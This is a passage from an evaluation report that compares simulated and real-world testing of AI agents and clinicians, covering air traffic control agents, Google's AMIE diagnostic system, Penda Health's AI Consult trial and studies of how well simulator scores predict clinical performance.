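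The case for human standards is weaker for the controlling competency. In the individual runs in January, Hawk scored higher than Falcon on it, which Carvell and colleagues attribute to Hawk's use of techniques that instructors recognise. Falcon's routes were more optimised but less orderly. An instructor who marks Falcon down may be penalising a good solution for looking odd. But a controller who has to take over from an agent or work next to it needs to understand what it is doing.

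### Whether the graders agreed

Because the grades depend on judgement, the researchers tested whether different instructors would grade the same run alike. They replayed 19 runs of about 30 minutes each, some controlled by trainees and some by agents, and at least seven instructors graded each run independently.

They measured agreement in several ways and report two of the figures. Spearman's correlation, which compares how two instructors rank the runs, averaged 0.59 across pairs of instructors. Kendall's W measures how far the whole group agrees on the order, from 0 to 1, and was 0.64. The two figures are not independent evidence, because with *m* instructors ranking the same runs:

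average Spearman correlation = (*m* × W − 1) ÷ (*m* − 1)

With seven instructors and a W of 0.64, this gives 0.58, almost exactly the reported value.

The researchers also shuffled each instructor's scores at random many times, and the shuffled scores never came close to this level of agreement. This shows only that the agreement wasn't due to chance. With a correlation of 0.59, instructors can still disagree considerably about a single run. If the scores followed a bell curve, two instructors would rank two random runs in the same order only about seven times in ten.

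This matters because the exam had one instructor's report for each run, while the agreement study had seven or more. Three reports and a separate assessor should even out some of the differences between instructors. A borderline grade could still depend on which instructor was watching, but the seven separate safety problems in the comments on Hawk are hard to attribute to one strict instructor.

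Instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees. This is encouraging, since they might have struggled to apply a course designed for people to agents that behave in unfamiliar ways. Their grades could still be wrong, because they had all learned the same idea of good controlling and could share blind spots.

### Whether the simulator matched the college's

The exam exercises contain planned conflicts, and a small error in how an aircraft climbs or turns could remove one or create another. The researchers therefore took logs of trainees' sessions on the college simulator, gave the same instructions at the same times in the twin, and measured how far apart the two versions of each aircraft ended up.

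| Exam exercise | Trainee runs | Average horizontal error | Average vertical error | Aircraft within limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet | 100% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet | 97.9% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet | 92.1% |

Instructors suggested the limits of 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet, which are half the required horizontal and vertical separation. The average errors are far smaller. The researchers checked the aircraft outside the limits by hand to confirm that their errors hadn't added or removed a conflict.

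This is good evidence that the agents took the same exam as the trainees. It is weaker evidence about real airspace, since the comparison was with another simulator. A later section covers how realistic a simulator needs to be.

It is also unknown how well the grades predict performance at work, because neither agent has controlled live traffic. Human trainees may provide some evidence. NATS now uses the twin to help select trainee controllers, and says the outcomes will become clearer once the first group has gone through the college and started work. Those outcomes would show whether the twin can identify good human controllers, but would not settle whether the grades predict how well agents would perform.

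### Nobody worked with the agents

Machine Basic Training is an exam with expert graders rather than a workflow simulation, because nobody had to use the agents or share a sector with them. The agents sent their instructions through software, so they never had to speak clearly over a busy radio channel or notice when a pilot read an instruction back incorrectly. The researchers fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance and left out human factors, which for a trainee include recovering from mistakes. Hawk and Falcon are not language models, so their grades are weak evidence of how a language model would do.

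The agents' future job may also differ from the one in the exam. Hawk and Falcon each ran a sector alone, but NATS's *Project Bluebird* page says that agents could one day help and possibly advise controllers. An agent that passed the exam could still give advice too late for a busy controller to use. If controllers reliably caught an agent's mistakes, it might be useful even after failing, although the intensive-care and copilot studies suggest that experts catch only some mistakes.

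An earlier Bluebird trial came closer to having an agent and human controllers work together. Karp and Iannotta reported in the magazine *Aerospace America* that an agent controlled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the sector above. The controllers then commented on the agent's performance, and their comments helped make the twin more realistic. The Turing Institute called the results promising, but the article gives no scores.

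In the most recent study, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), working controllers only watched and thought aloud while Hawk and Falcon ran a simulated sector. The display marked which other aircraft each agent was taking into account and showed Falcon's plans. The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling. They thought Hawk was too cautious about one aircraft catching up with another, because the difference in speed was only 12 knots. They also couldn't understand why Hawk kept steering an aircraft that could have gone back to its own route.

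The instructors' trust fell as the agents made more mistakes. One said that when an agent repeatedly fails to act early on a pair of aircraft, "you become a lot more negative". On a real shift, a controller who felt that way might start ignoring the agent's good advice too. The study couldn't test this because the controllers had no decisions to make.

It is unclear how controllers would adapt to an agent, and this is a serious gap because they adapt to each other all the time. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) watched and interviewed controllers in two UK operations rooms. They found that controllers take shortcuts with experienced colleagues they know well and work more formally with newcomers. According to the paper, nobody has yet settled how agents would be used. A controller might supervise an agent that runs the sector, or run the sector and accept or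 reject the agent's suggestions. Supervising could erode the skills needed to step in. UK controllers must already spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified for their sector.

NATS also planned a silent trial for 2026. An agent would receive live data about real flights and control copies of them in the twin, and researchers would compare its decisions with those of the controllers on duty. Data would flow only one way, so the agent could not affect any aircraft. Like any silent trial, this one could not show how controllers would respond to the agent. No results seem to have been published.

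The regulator has not yet said what evidence it would accept. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case built around an imagined trial, notes that the UK has no established route for approving agents that learn by trial and error for use with live traffic. Pepper and colleagues write that no complete framework exists for approving digital twins in air traffic management, and that it is unclear whether a twin and the agents trained in it should be approved together or separately.

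In *Enabling Safe AI-Driven Innovation in UK Aviation* (2026), a February letter to ministers, the CAA promised initial guidance on AI for early 2027 that would build on existing rules. In its Growth Duty report that July, the CAA (2026) again aimed to provide the industry with initial guidance by the end of the 2026/27 financial year. Neither document mentions Bluebird or says whether passing an exam like this one would count towards approval.

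## A diagnostic agent tested first with patient actors and then with patients

Google built AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) to interview patients and suggest diagnoses. Unlike Hawk and Falcon, it has gone from simulation to real work, and it is one of the few AI agents with published results from both. It outperformed doctors in consultations with patient actors. In a Boston clinic, its diagnoses were about as good as the clinicians', but its plans were less practical, and several problems came up that had not appeared in the tests with actors.

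### The exam with patient actors

Google's researchers based their test of AMIE, a diagnostic agent, on a standard medical school exam in which students see a series of patient actors while examiners mark them. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which was held by text chat with 159 scenarios and 20 primary care physicians from Canada and India. Actors played each scenario twice, once with a physician and once with AMIE, in random order, and did not know which one they were talking to.

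Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024) gave an earlier account of the first 149 scenarios in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*. The actors were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners who had taken part in such exams before. Conversations lasted at most 20 minutes. Nobody was ill, and a wrong diagnosis could not hurt anyone.

After each conversation, AMIE and the physician each ranked between three and ten possible diagnoses. Specialists who did not know whether they were assessing AMIE or a physician rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. AMIE's list was also more likely to include the correct diagnosis, whether the researchers counted only the first entry or all ten. The physicians listed 5.36 conditions on average, which put them at a disadvantage when the researchers counted longer lists, but not when they counted only the first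 entry.

To find out where the advantage came from, the researchers had AMIE make diagnoses from the physicians' conversations. It did about as well as it had with its own conversations. AMIE seemed to be no better than the physicians at getting information out of people, but better at interpreting it. Actors who have learned a script and know how a medical interview goes are probably much easier to question than the Oxford volunteers, who often left out symptoms that the chatbot needed.

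Tu and colleagues point out that the physicians were not used to text chat, and that nearly all the scenarios involved a disease, whereas much of primary care is ruling disease out. In a separate test with simulated users, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate for those with low English literacy.

A later version of AMIE also handled treatment. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios, each with three visits. Specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of first visits, compared with 72% for the physicians. Its treatment recommendations were precise enough in 96% of first visits, compared with 62% for the physicians. The physicians did not do significantly better on any measure.

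The same paper includes RxQA, a benchmark of 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines. With reference material available, AMIE answered 57.9% of the harder questions correctly and physicians answered 47.8%. On the easier questions, the difference was not statistically significant. AMIE also did at least as well as physicians in the simulated visits with actors, and specialists found its treatments appropriate in about nine in ten of those visits. That is much higher than its score on the harder questions, but the two figures are not directly comparable because pharmacists had rated those questions as difficult.

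### In the Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on AMIE's conversations with patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025.

AMIE had a smaller role with real patients than in the exam. Patients with an urgent appointment chatted with it up to five days beforehand. It took their history and told them about possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The clinician received the transcript and a summary. AMIE also wrote a plan for tests and treatment, but the researchers kept the plan from patients and clinicians and used it only for evaluation.

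The patients had more at stake than the actors because they had symptoms of their own and an appointment that depended partly on what they said. The researchers paid them $25, and raised this to $50 when recruitment was slow. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

A physician watched every conversation through screen sharing and could stop it if someone was at risk of immediate harm, the AI caused serious distress, clinical harm was possible, or the patient asked to stop. After the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment to review all the data, then resumed without changing the protocol.

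Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished, and the supervisors did not stop any of those 100 conversations. This is limited evidence of safety, partly because the true rate of stops could still be about 3%. The supervisors also had no reason to interrupt for an error that could wait a few minutes, because they spoke to each patient straight afterwards.

Supervisors added something on three occasions. One asked more about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE after it wrongly said a past operation was still to come. The study has since appeared in *The Lancet* (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six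 chats.

Ninety-eight patients attended their appointments. Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis first for 55 patients (56%), in its top three for 73 (75%) and somewhere in its list for 88 (90%).

These figures may be somewhat too high. The doctors who reviewed the records had not seen AMIE's list, but many of the clinicians who wrote the records had. For 52 of the 98 patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement. In the Madrid copilot study, doctors' diagnoses matched the AI's suggestions more often when the doctors could see those suggestions, and the same may have happened here. AMIE's accuracy was slightly higher for the patients without a confirming test, as we would expect if its list had influenced the clinicians.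 But the difference was not statistically significant, and those patients may have had simpler illnesses.

Three evaluators per patient then rated AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses and plans without knowing which were AMIE's. The table shows how many of the 98 patients had a diagnosis or plan whose median rating was the highest on a five-point scale.

| Measure | AMIE | Clinicians | Statistically significant difference |
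|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of diagnoses | 59 | 66 | No |
| Appropriateness of plan | 64 | 74 | No |
| Safety of plan | 86 | 87 | No |
| Practicality of plan | 73 | 91 | Yes |
| Cost-effectiveness of plan | 66 | 86 | Yes |

The lack of a significant difference does not show that AMIE and the clinicians were equally good. For example, four of AMIE's plans, but none of the clinicians', received an unfavourable rating for appropriateness. In direct comparisons, however, evaluators preferred the clinicians' plans for 26 patients and AMIE's for 25, and rated the rest equal.

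### The two sets of results side by side

| Outcome | Finding | With patient actors | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried over | Doctors rate AMIE's conversations highly | Better than physicians on most measures | Mostly very favourable |
| Carried over | AMIE usually lists the right diagnosis | More often than physicians | For 90% of patients |
| Shrank | AMIE's lead in diagnosis | Significant | No significant difference |
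| Shrank | AMIE's lead in planning | 95% of first-visit plans appropriate, against 72% | No lead, and clinicians better on practicality and cost |
| Shrank | Approval from the person in the patient's role | Better than physicians on 25 of 26 measures | Favourable overall, but lower than actors' ratings |
| Clinic only | Delays | Different computing setup | Change of model after 50 conversations |
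| Clinic only | System failures | Different computing setup | 5 of the 114 patients who started |
| Clinic only | Real complaint differs from the stated one | Script fixes the complaint | 2 of the 114 |
| Clinic only | Clinician has no chance to read the transcript | No later appointment | 16 of 60 surveys |

Approval fell mainly on questions of trust. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. The actors had little reason to worry about confidentiality because their illnesses were invented. Doctors' ratings could not replace those of patients either, because the doctors who read the transcripts rated AMIE higher than the patients who had talked to it on all four questions that both groups answered, including how much empathy it showed. The patients' general attitudes towards AI did improve after they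 used AMIE, and remained better after the appointment.

The delays began because the research computers could not keep up, so the team replaced AMIE's underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. Brodeur and colleagues expected the switch to reduce quality only slightly, but the accuracy figures are averages over two models as a result.

Two patients turned out to want help with something other than the complaint on their chart. One conversation turned to a pregnancy and the other to a mental health problem, both of which the study had tried to exclude. A patient actor would raise a different concern only if the scriptwriter had thought to include it.

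The unread transcripts may be the most important problem that appeared only in the clinic, because AMIE's interview can't help a clinician who never sees it. Research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it, which took time. Clinicians returned surveys for only 60 of the 98 visits. If the busiest clinicians were the least likely to answer, the true share of unread transcripts was higher than the reported 27%. When clinicians had read the material, they found it helpful in 75% of cases, and in 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Some complained that it arrived at the wrong time and made them prepare for the same patient twice.

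A better simulation could have caught some of these problems. Running many conversations at once might have exposed the delays, and a mock clinic could have shown whether clinicians with a full list of patients opened the transcripts. Brodeur and colleagues mention an earlier simulated study in which AMIE passed its notes to an overseeing physician, and did better at this than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians. But the overseeing physicians presumably read the notes because that was their task in the study, so it doesn't show whether busy clinicians would.

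The study itself caused other difficulties. Screen sharing required a laptop or desktop computer, a special login and several permissions, and many patients needed help with the setup. A product without a live supervisor would avoid most of these difficulties, but nobody would be there to correct the date of the operation.

### Why AMIE's lead disappeared

AMIE did not necessarily perform worse with real patients than with actors, since the clinicians' working conditions changed at least as much as AMIE's. In the exam, physicians had to type into an unfamiliar chat window. In Boston, clinicians spoke to patients in person or remotely, could consult their records, and could examine those they saw in person. Most also had the transcript of AMIE's chat, while AMIE had only the chat itself.

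Google's Fitbit study fits this explanation. Breda and colleagues asked doctors to make their own diagnoses from the agent's conversations and then rank the unlabelled lists. The agent's list came first 53.3% of the time, but the doctors had only the transcripts and could not question the patients. So the AI did better in the two studies that limited doctors to text, and showed no significant lead in the one where they worked normally. This pattern is only suggestive, because the three studies used different agents and patients. If the explanation is right, the exam's main fault was that it handicapped the physicians, and a hospital relying on the exam would have overestimated how much AMIE could add to ordinary care.

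AMIE's plans may also have been less practical because it lacked the records and the physical examination. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that it therefore had to consider more possible illnesses and proposed more tests. If so, access to records might improve its plans more than a better model would.

The way the researchers scored plans probably contributed too. Liévin and colleagues based their scenarios on clinical guidelines and gave credit for precise recommendations that followed them. A plan can follow a guideline exactly and still be expensive or hard to arrange. Their closest measure of cost was whether a plan avoided inappropriate investigations. On the third visit, physicians' plans did so 90% of the time and AMIE's 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A more direct question about cost might have revealed the weakness before AMIE reached the clinic.

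Several other differences make the comparison imprecise. In the first exam, AMIE ran on PaLM 2, an older Google model, with additional medical training. In the clinic, it ran on Gemini 2.5 without that training. A stronger model could have offset any drop in performance from moving from actors to patients, so the similar results could hide a real difference between the settings.

The volunteers were also younger than the clinic's usual patients. Only 39% said they were 50 or older, whereas people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits in that period. Supervisors noticed that older patients often took longer because they typed slowly and had more medicines and illnesses to describe. A study with a typical mix of ages might have found more unfinished conversations.

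The patients knew a physician was watching, which may have discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. None of them needed emergency care, so the study could not show whether AMIE would recognise a patient who did.

Finally, every patient in Boston used AMIE, so without a control group the study can't show whether their appointments went better than they otherwise would have. A randomised trial by Google, which Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes as ongoing, could show this. Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced in February that the trial would compare AI with standard practice for patients of Included Health, a US healthcare provider. In August 2026, Google announced a newer version of AMIE that can hold video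 consultations and guide patients through a physical examination, but the evidence for this version comes from tests with patient actors.

### AI Consult in Kenya

AI Consult, the tool that Penda Health's clinics use in Nairobi, already has results from a randomised trial. It reads what a clinician enters in the patient's record and raises a red alert if something looks wrong or harmful, though the clinician can ignore the alert.

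Penda first tested a version of the tool that gave advice only when clinicians asked for it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports that Penda audited 100 randomly chosen cases from this version's early use and saw some improvements in care, which gave its quality team the confidence to continue. The second version gave advice automatically. In a study of about 40,000 visits, clinicians using it kept more complete notes and made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

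*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports the randomised trial, which ran from April to July 2025. It involved 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly gave 52 of them access to AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients who had come to the clinics for care. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the trial one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves results for patients, not only clinicians' performance or results in simulated cases.

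| Result | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

In the first row, treatment failed slightly more often with AI Consult, but the odds ratio is below 1, which favours AI Consult, because it is adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, this imbalance makes the raw percentages misleading. The difference could still be due to chance, since the researchers estimate that the true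 effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

The trial confirmed the 40,000-visit study's finding that AI Consult improved notes and the decisions recorded in them. But these improvements did not lead to noticeably healthier patients after two weeks.

Better notes may not always have meant better care. The experts who rated diagnoses and plans were reviewing what clinicians had written, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. The researchers found no difference on more direct measures, such as whether patients with a fever received the right antibiotics or malnourished children received a diagnosis. But some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed a modest improvement.

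Another possible reason is that clinicians did not act on much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6%. As in the Oxford trial, much of the potential benefit was lost when people decided what to do with the model's answer, although these users were practitioners treating real patients.

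A benchmark of the model would have missed this. AI Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4o in the trial. OpenAI reports that its later o3 model scored twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, but clinicians who follow a fifth of the advice completely would not get the full benefit of the improvement. A workflow simulation with seeded errors could have measured how clinicians respond to alerts. Penda's audit and its 40,000-visit study both used live visits, so they show how well early field results predict later ones but not how well a simulation would.

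During live use, the record system also had an error that only an operating clinic would have. It briefly gave some of the control group access to AI Consult, affecting 45 visits before staff corrected it.

Two weeks may have been too short to see some of the benefits. Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her pick up an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed and began treating. She said that on any other day she would have missed it and the child would have gone home. In that case, the child might well have seemed fine 14 days later, and the trial would not have counted the visit as a failure. Hospital admissions and deaths would be more meaningful measures, but they are so rare in primary care that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients, according to simulations cited by Agweyu and colleagues.

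## Whether clinicians' results in a simulator predict their results at work

AMIE provides only one pair of results to compare, from patient actors and from a clinic. There are far more pairs for human clinicians, whom researchers have scored both in simulators and at work. The two scores are often correlated, but sometimes so weakly that a simulator exam would misjudge many test-takers. There is less evidence about whole systems, such as prescribing software or a new ward, although it is closer to what a hospital needs to know about an AI agent.

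### What a correlation means for a pass mark

Suppose 100 nurses take a simulator exam and the top 50 pass. A researcher later ranks all 100 by how well they work on the ward. If the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0, about 25 of the nurses who passed will be in the top half at work. If it is 1, all 50 will be. For values in between, and scores that follow a bell curve in both settings, the chance that someone in the top half in the simulator is also in the top half at work is:

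chance = ½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

Here *r* is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. For a correlation of 0.5, the arcsine is π/6, so the chance is ½ + ⅙, or two in three. About 33 of the 50 nurses who passed would be in the better half at work and 17 would not. The other 17 nurses in the better half would have failed the exam. With a correlation of 0.2, the chance is about 56%, so the exam would pass 28 of the nurses in the better half, only three more than a coin toss would.

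Extreme simulator scores are better than middling ones at predicting whether a clinician is above or below average at work. With a correlation of 0.5, a nurse who beats 84% of colleagues in the simulator has a 28% chance of being below average at work, and one who beats 98% has a 12% chance. An exam like this is therefore better at identifying a few people who may need extra supervision than at separating the better half of a group from the worse half.

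A correlation also doesn't show whether the overall level of performance is the same in both settings. If nurses caught 90% of errors on average in the simulator, and each nurse's rate was exactly 20 percentage points lower on the ward, the correlation would be perfect, but the simulator results would still be much too high as predictions of performance on the ward.

Finally, noise in either measurement lowers the correlation:

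observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability in the simulator × reliability at work)

Reliability is how well a measure would correlate with a repeat of itself. If the true correlation between performance in the simulator and on the ward is 0.7, and the reliability of the simulator measure is 0.8 and that of the ward measure is 0.5, researchers will observe a correlation of only about 0.44. A low correlation may therefore mean that they measured performance on the ward unreliably.

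### Doctors, physiotherapists and dental students

A meta-analysis of research up to February 2013 pooled 33 studies with 1,203 participants, most of them doctors in training. Simulator scores had a correlation of 0.51 with what clinicians did at work (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.62) and 0.44 with how long they took. The correlation with patients' outcomes was 0.24, with a confidence interval that included zero (−0.02 to 0.47).

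We would expect a weaker link with patients' health, which also depends on the illness and on everyone else who treats the patient. In Kenya, AI Consult improved clinicians' recorded decisions without making patients noticeably healthier. Only five of the 33 studies measured patients' outcomes, and newer research has not filled the gap. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education*, a 2026 review, covers the related question of whether simulator training helps patients and describes the evidence on deaths and serious complications as limited.

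The studies in the meta-analysis averaged about 36 participants, and small studies can easily produce a correlation that is too high. One of the strongest later results also comes from a small study. In *Simulation versus real-world performance*, Weersink, Hall and colleagues (2019) scored emergency medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) at Queen's University in Canada on resuscitating critically ill patients. In the simulator, the residents handled up to four scripted emergencies, with actors as the nurse and respiratory technologist. In the emergency department, supervisors used the same form to score them with real patients. The main score reflected how far the supervisor would trust the resident to work unsupervised.

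The correlation between residents' scores in the simulator and at work was 0.63, but only 17 of the 28 residents had enough scores to be included. With so small a sample, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.85. Residents also helped decide which real cases were scored and may have picked ones that went well. Their average was 4.19 at work and 3.34 in the simulator. The group ranged from first-year to fifth-year residents, so some of the correlation may reflect senior residents doing better in both settings. The correlation could be weaker among residents in the same year.

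*Simulation-based clinical assessment identifies threshold competence to practise physiotherapy in Australia* (Moss, Barnett-Harris and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a promising result can shrink. The participants were physiotherapists who had trained abroad and wanted to register in Australia, and their exam results decided whether they could practise there. In each 90-minute exam, two assessors watched a candidate assess and treat either a hospital patient or a trained actor.

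In the pilot, 25 candidates took three exams with actors and three in a hospital, and the correlation between the scores was 0.506. In the main study, 144 candidates took three exams with actors and one in a hospital, and the correlation fell to 0.279. The correlation was significant in only one of the three practice areas, musculoskeletal care.

Moss and colleagues describe the simulated and hospital exams as having a good level of equivalence, partly because candidates got the same pass or fail result in both 58.3% of the time. Two unrelated exams with the same pass rates (44.4% for the simulated exams and 55.6% for the hospital ones) would have agreed about 49% of the time, so the observed agreement is only about 9 percentage points better than chance.

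The correlation shows that the simulated and hospital exams often disagreed, but not which was right. The problem may have been the hospital exam, where candidates were given whichever suitable patient was available that day, so one might face a much harder case than another. Two assessors were also in the room, so the exam could have been a poor guide to ordinary work. The Australian Physiotherapy Council has used only simulated exams since April 2019. Every candidate now gets a standardised case, and waiting times have fallen from over a year to under two months. Those are good reasons for the change, but they don't show that the new exam predicts who will treat patients well.

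The largest of these studies found the weakest correlation. *Do Pre-Clinical Summative Assessments Predict a Student's Clinical Performance?* (Andreani, Gunaratne and colleagues, 2025) compared 484 University of Sydney dental students' marks for simulator work on plastic or extracted teeth with their marks for treating patients the following year. Both sets of marks counted towards their degrees. The marks correlated significantly only in restorative dentistry, which covers fillings and similar repairs, and the correlation there was 0.15.

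| Group | People | Correlation | Chance of staying in the top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency residents | 17 | 0.63 | 72% |
| Physiotherapists, pilot | 25 | 0.51 | 67% |
| Physiotherapists, main study | 144 | 0.28 | 59% |
| Dental students, restorative dentistry | 484 | 0.15 | 55% |
| Dental students, gum treatment | 484 | 0.04 | 51% |
| Dental students, root canals on extracted teeth | 288 | 0.04 | 51% |
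| Dental students, root canals on plastic teeth | 154 | −0.01 | 50% |

The last column is approximate because it comes from the formula above. The correlations are lower in larger groups, as would happen if small studies exaggerated them. But the tasks also differ, and leading a resuscitation in a simulator may resemble leading a real one more than drilling a plastic tooth resembles treating a patient. The dental school also used its simulator exams to decide which students were ready for patients. If it held back the weakest, the remaining students would have been more alike in skill, which lowers a correlation.

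The dental students also sat written exams, the nearest equivalent here to a benchmark. Their written marks correlated with their clinic marks at between 0.13 and 0.17 in all three subjects. The simulator, though more realistic, predicted clinic marks no better than the written exams did in restorative dentistry, and worse in the other two subjects.

### Diagnostic skill and willingness to act

All these studies gave each person one overall score, which can hide that a simulator measures one part of the job well and another badly. Emergency physicians in hospitals without a trauma centre have to recognise which injured patients are in serious danger, and then decide whether to transfer them to a hospital that can treat them. *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* (Mohan, Switzer and colleagues, 2026) separated these two parts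 of the decision.

The researchers built an online game in which physicians looked after up to 36 patients in 45 minutes. Thirteen patients had severe injuries, 13 had minor ones and 10 had other problems. Severely injured patients could deteriorate and die if the player neglected them. Of 180 physicians invited, 45 played and were paid $100 to $150. Nothing else depended on their score. The researchers also obtained records of the injured patients that 38 of these physicians had treated since 2021.

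If *H* is the share of severely injured patients a physician transfers and *F* is the share of patients with minor injuries, the two measures are:

diagnostic skill = ln(*H* ÷ (1 − *H*)) − ln(*F* ÷ (1 − *F*))

reluctance to transfer = −ln(*F* ÷ (1 − *F*))

Physicians were about as good at telling severely injured patients from others at work as they were in the game, but they were far less willing to transfer anyone at work. In the game, they transferred 84% of severely injured patients and 37% of the others, which gives a skill score of about 2.2 and a reluctance score of about 0.5. A skill score of 0 would mean that a physician transferred both groups at the same rate, whatever that rate was. In a typical year of real work, a physician saw nine severely injured patients and transferred two, and saw 579 with minor injuries and transferred 15, which gives a skill score of about 2.4 and a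 reluctance score of about 3.6.

Based on the game, one would have expected 84% of severely injured patients to be transferred, but the real figure was closer to a fifth. Physicians' results in the game also didn't reveal which of them were more reluctant to transfer patients. The correlation for reluctance was 0.22, with an interval that included zero.

Physicians' diagnostic skill in the game did not correlate with their diagnostic skill at work among the 38 physicians as a whole. Among those who saw at least ten severely injured patients a year, the correlation was 0.46, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.76. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, which makes it more credible, but they had wanted 64 participants. The difference may be due to noise, because one unusual case can considerably change the real-world score of a physician who sees only four severely injured patients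 a year. Or the game may not capture how less experienced physicians think.

Mohan and colleagues suspect that they made transfers too easy. To speed up play, they had cut the available tests and treatments from 250 in an earlier version to 25, and removed much of the effort of deciding where a patient should go. The frequency of severe injuries in the game may also matter. Half of the injured patients were severely hurt, compared with about one in 65 at work, and a physician who has just transferred three patients may find it easier to transfer a fourth. Seeded errors could distort a test of an AI agent in the same way, by making nurses more willing to reject drafts without making them better at spotting bad ones.

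Most of the physicians interviewed found the game realistic, and one praised it for "recreating the chaos", but their willingness to transfer patients in the game was very different from their willingness at work. Mohan and colleagues conclude that the game is good enough to help develop training in diagnosis, but not to replace assessment at work.

### Testing the prescribing system

A hospital about to introduce an agent usually cares more about whether the whole arrangement is safe than about which nurse is best. The closest medical precedent for testing this is a test of electronic prescribing run by the Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that rates hospitals. Almost 3,000 hospitals took it in 2024.

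*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how the test works. A hospital enters 10 to 14 fictitious patients into the record system it uses every day, including ages, allergies, diagnoses and test results. Someone licensed to prescribe then orders a set of medicines for these patients and notes any warnings that appear. Many of the orders are dangerous, and the designers based them on real cases in which patients were seriously harmed or died, according to *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*. The score is the share of unsafe orders that triggered the right warning.

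The test falls between a benchmark and a workflow simulation, as this report defines them. It has fixed cases and a fixed scoring rule, but it runs on the hospital's own system, with all its local settings. A practitioner takes part only to place the orders and record what appears. The test does not measure whether a busy doctor would read the warning or click past it.

Scores can differ greatly when the test is run on the installed system. Co and colleagues tested Medi-Span, a commercial database that supplies drug warnings to record systems, on its own with every warning switched on, and it scored 94%. Hospitals that had installed it averaged 65.7% in 2018, with individual scores ranging from 24.2% to 100%.

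| Type of error | Medi-Span on its own | Hospital average |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22.0% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's illness | 100% | 36.1% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 100% | 78.0% |
| Patient allergic to the drug | 100% | 96.6% |
| Wrong route, such as by mouth or injection | 50% | 95.3% |
| Potentially fatal orders | 100% | 81.2% |

The hospitals had bought the same product, so the differences must have come from how they set it up. The choice of record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Some hospitals had presumably switched off warnings on purpose, because prescribers who see too many soon stop reading them. Two of the five authors work for Wolters Kluwer, which makes Medi-Span and would benefit from a finding that the installation is at fault rather than the product. But the range of hospital scores is hard to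 explain any other way. A hospital buying an AI agent should expect the same problem, and neither the developer's benchmark nor a simulation at another hospital would show what the buyer's own settings had changed.

The test also helps hospitals find and repair such faults. In its first large round, reported by the Leapfrog Group (2010), the systems at 214 hospitals missed half of the routine errors and a third of the potentially fatal ones. Nearly all the hospitals did better on a retest after changing their systems and procedures. They may have fixed the particular warnings their systems had just failed to give, much as Hawk's developers could have prepared it for exercises it had already seen. The standard published by the Leapfrog Group (2026) still requires a system to warn of only 60% of common, serious errors.

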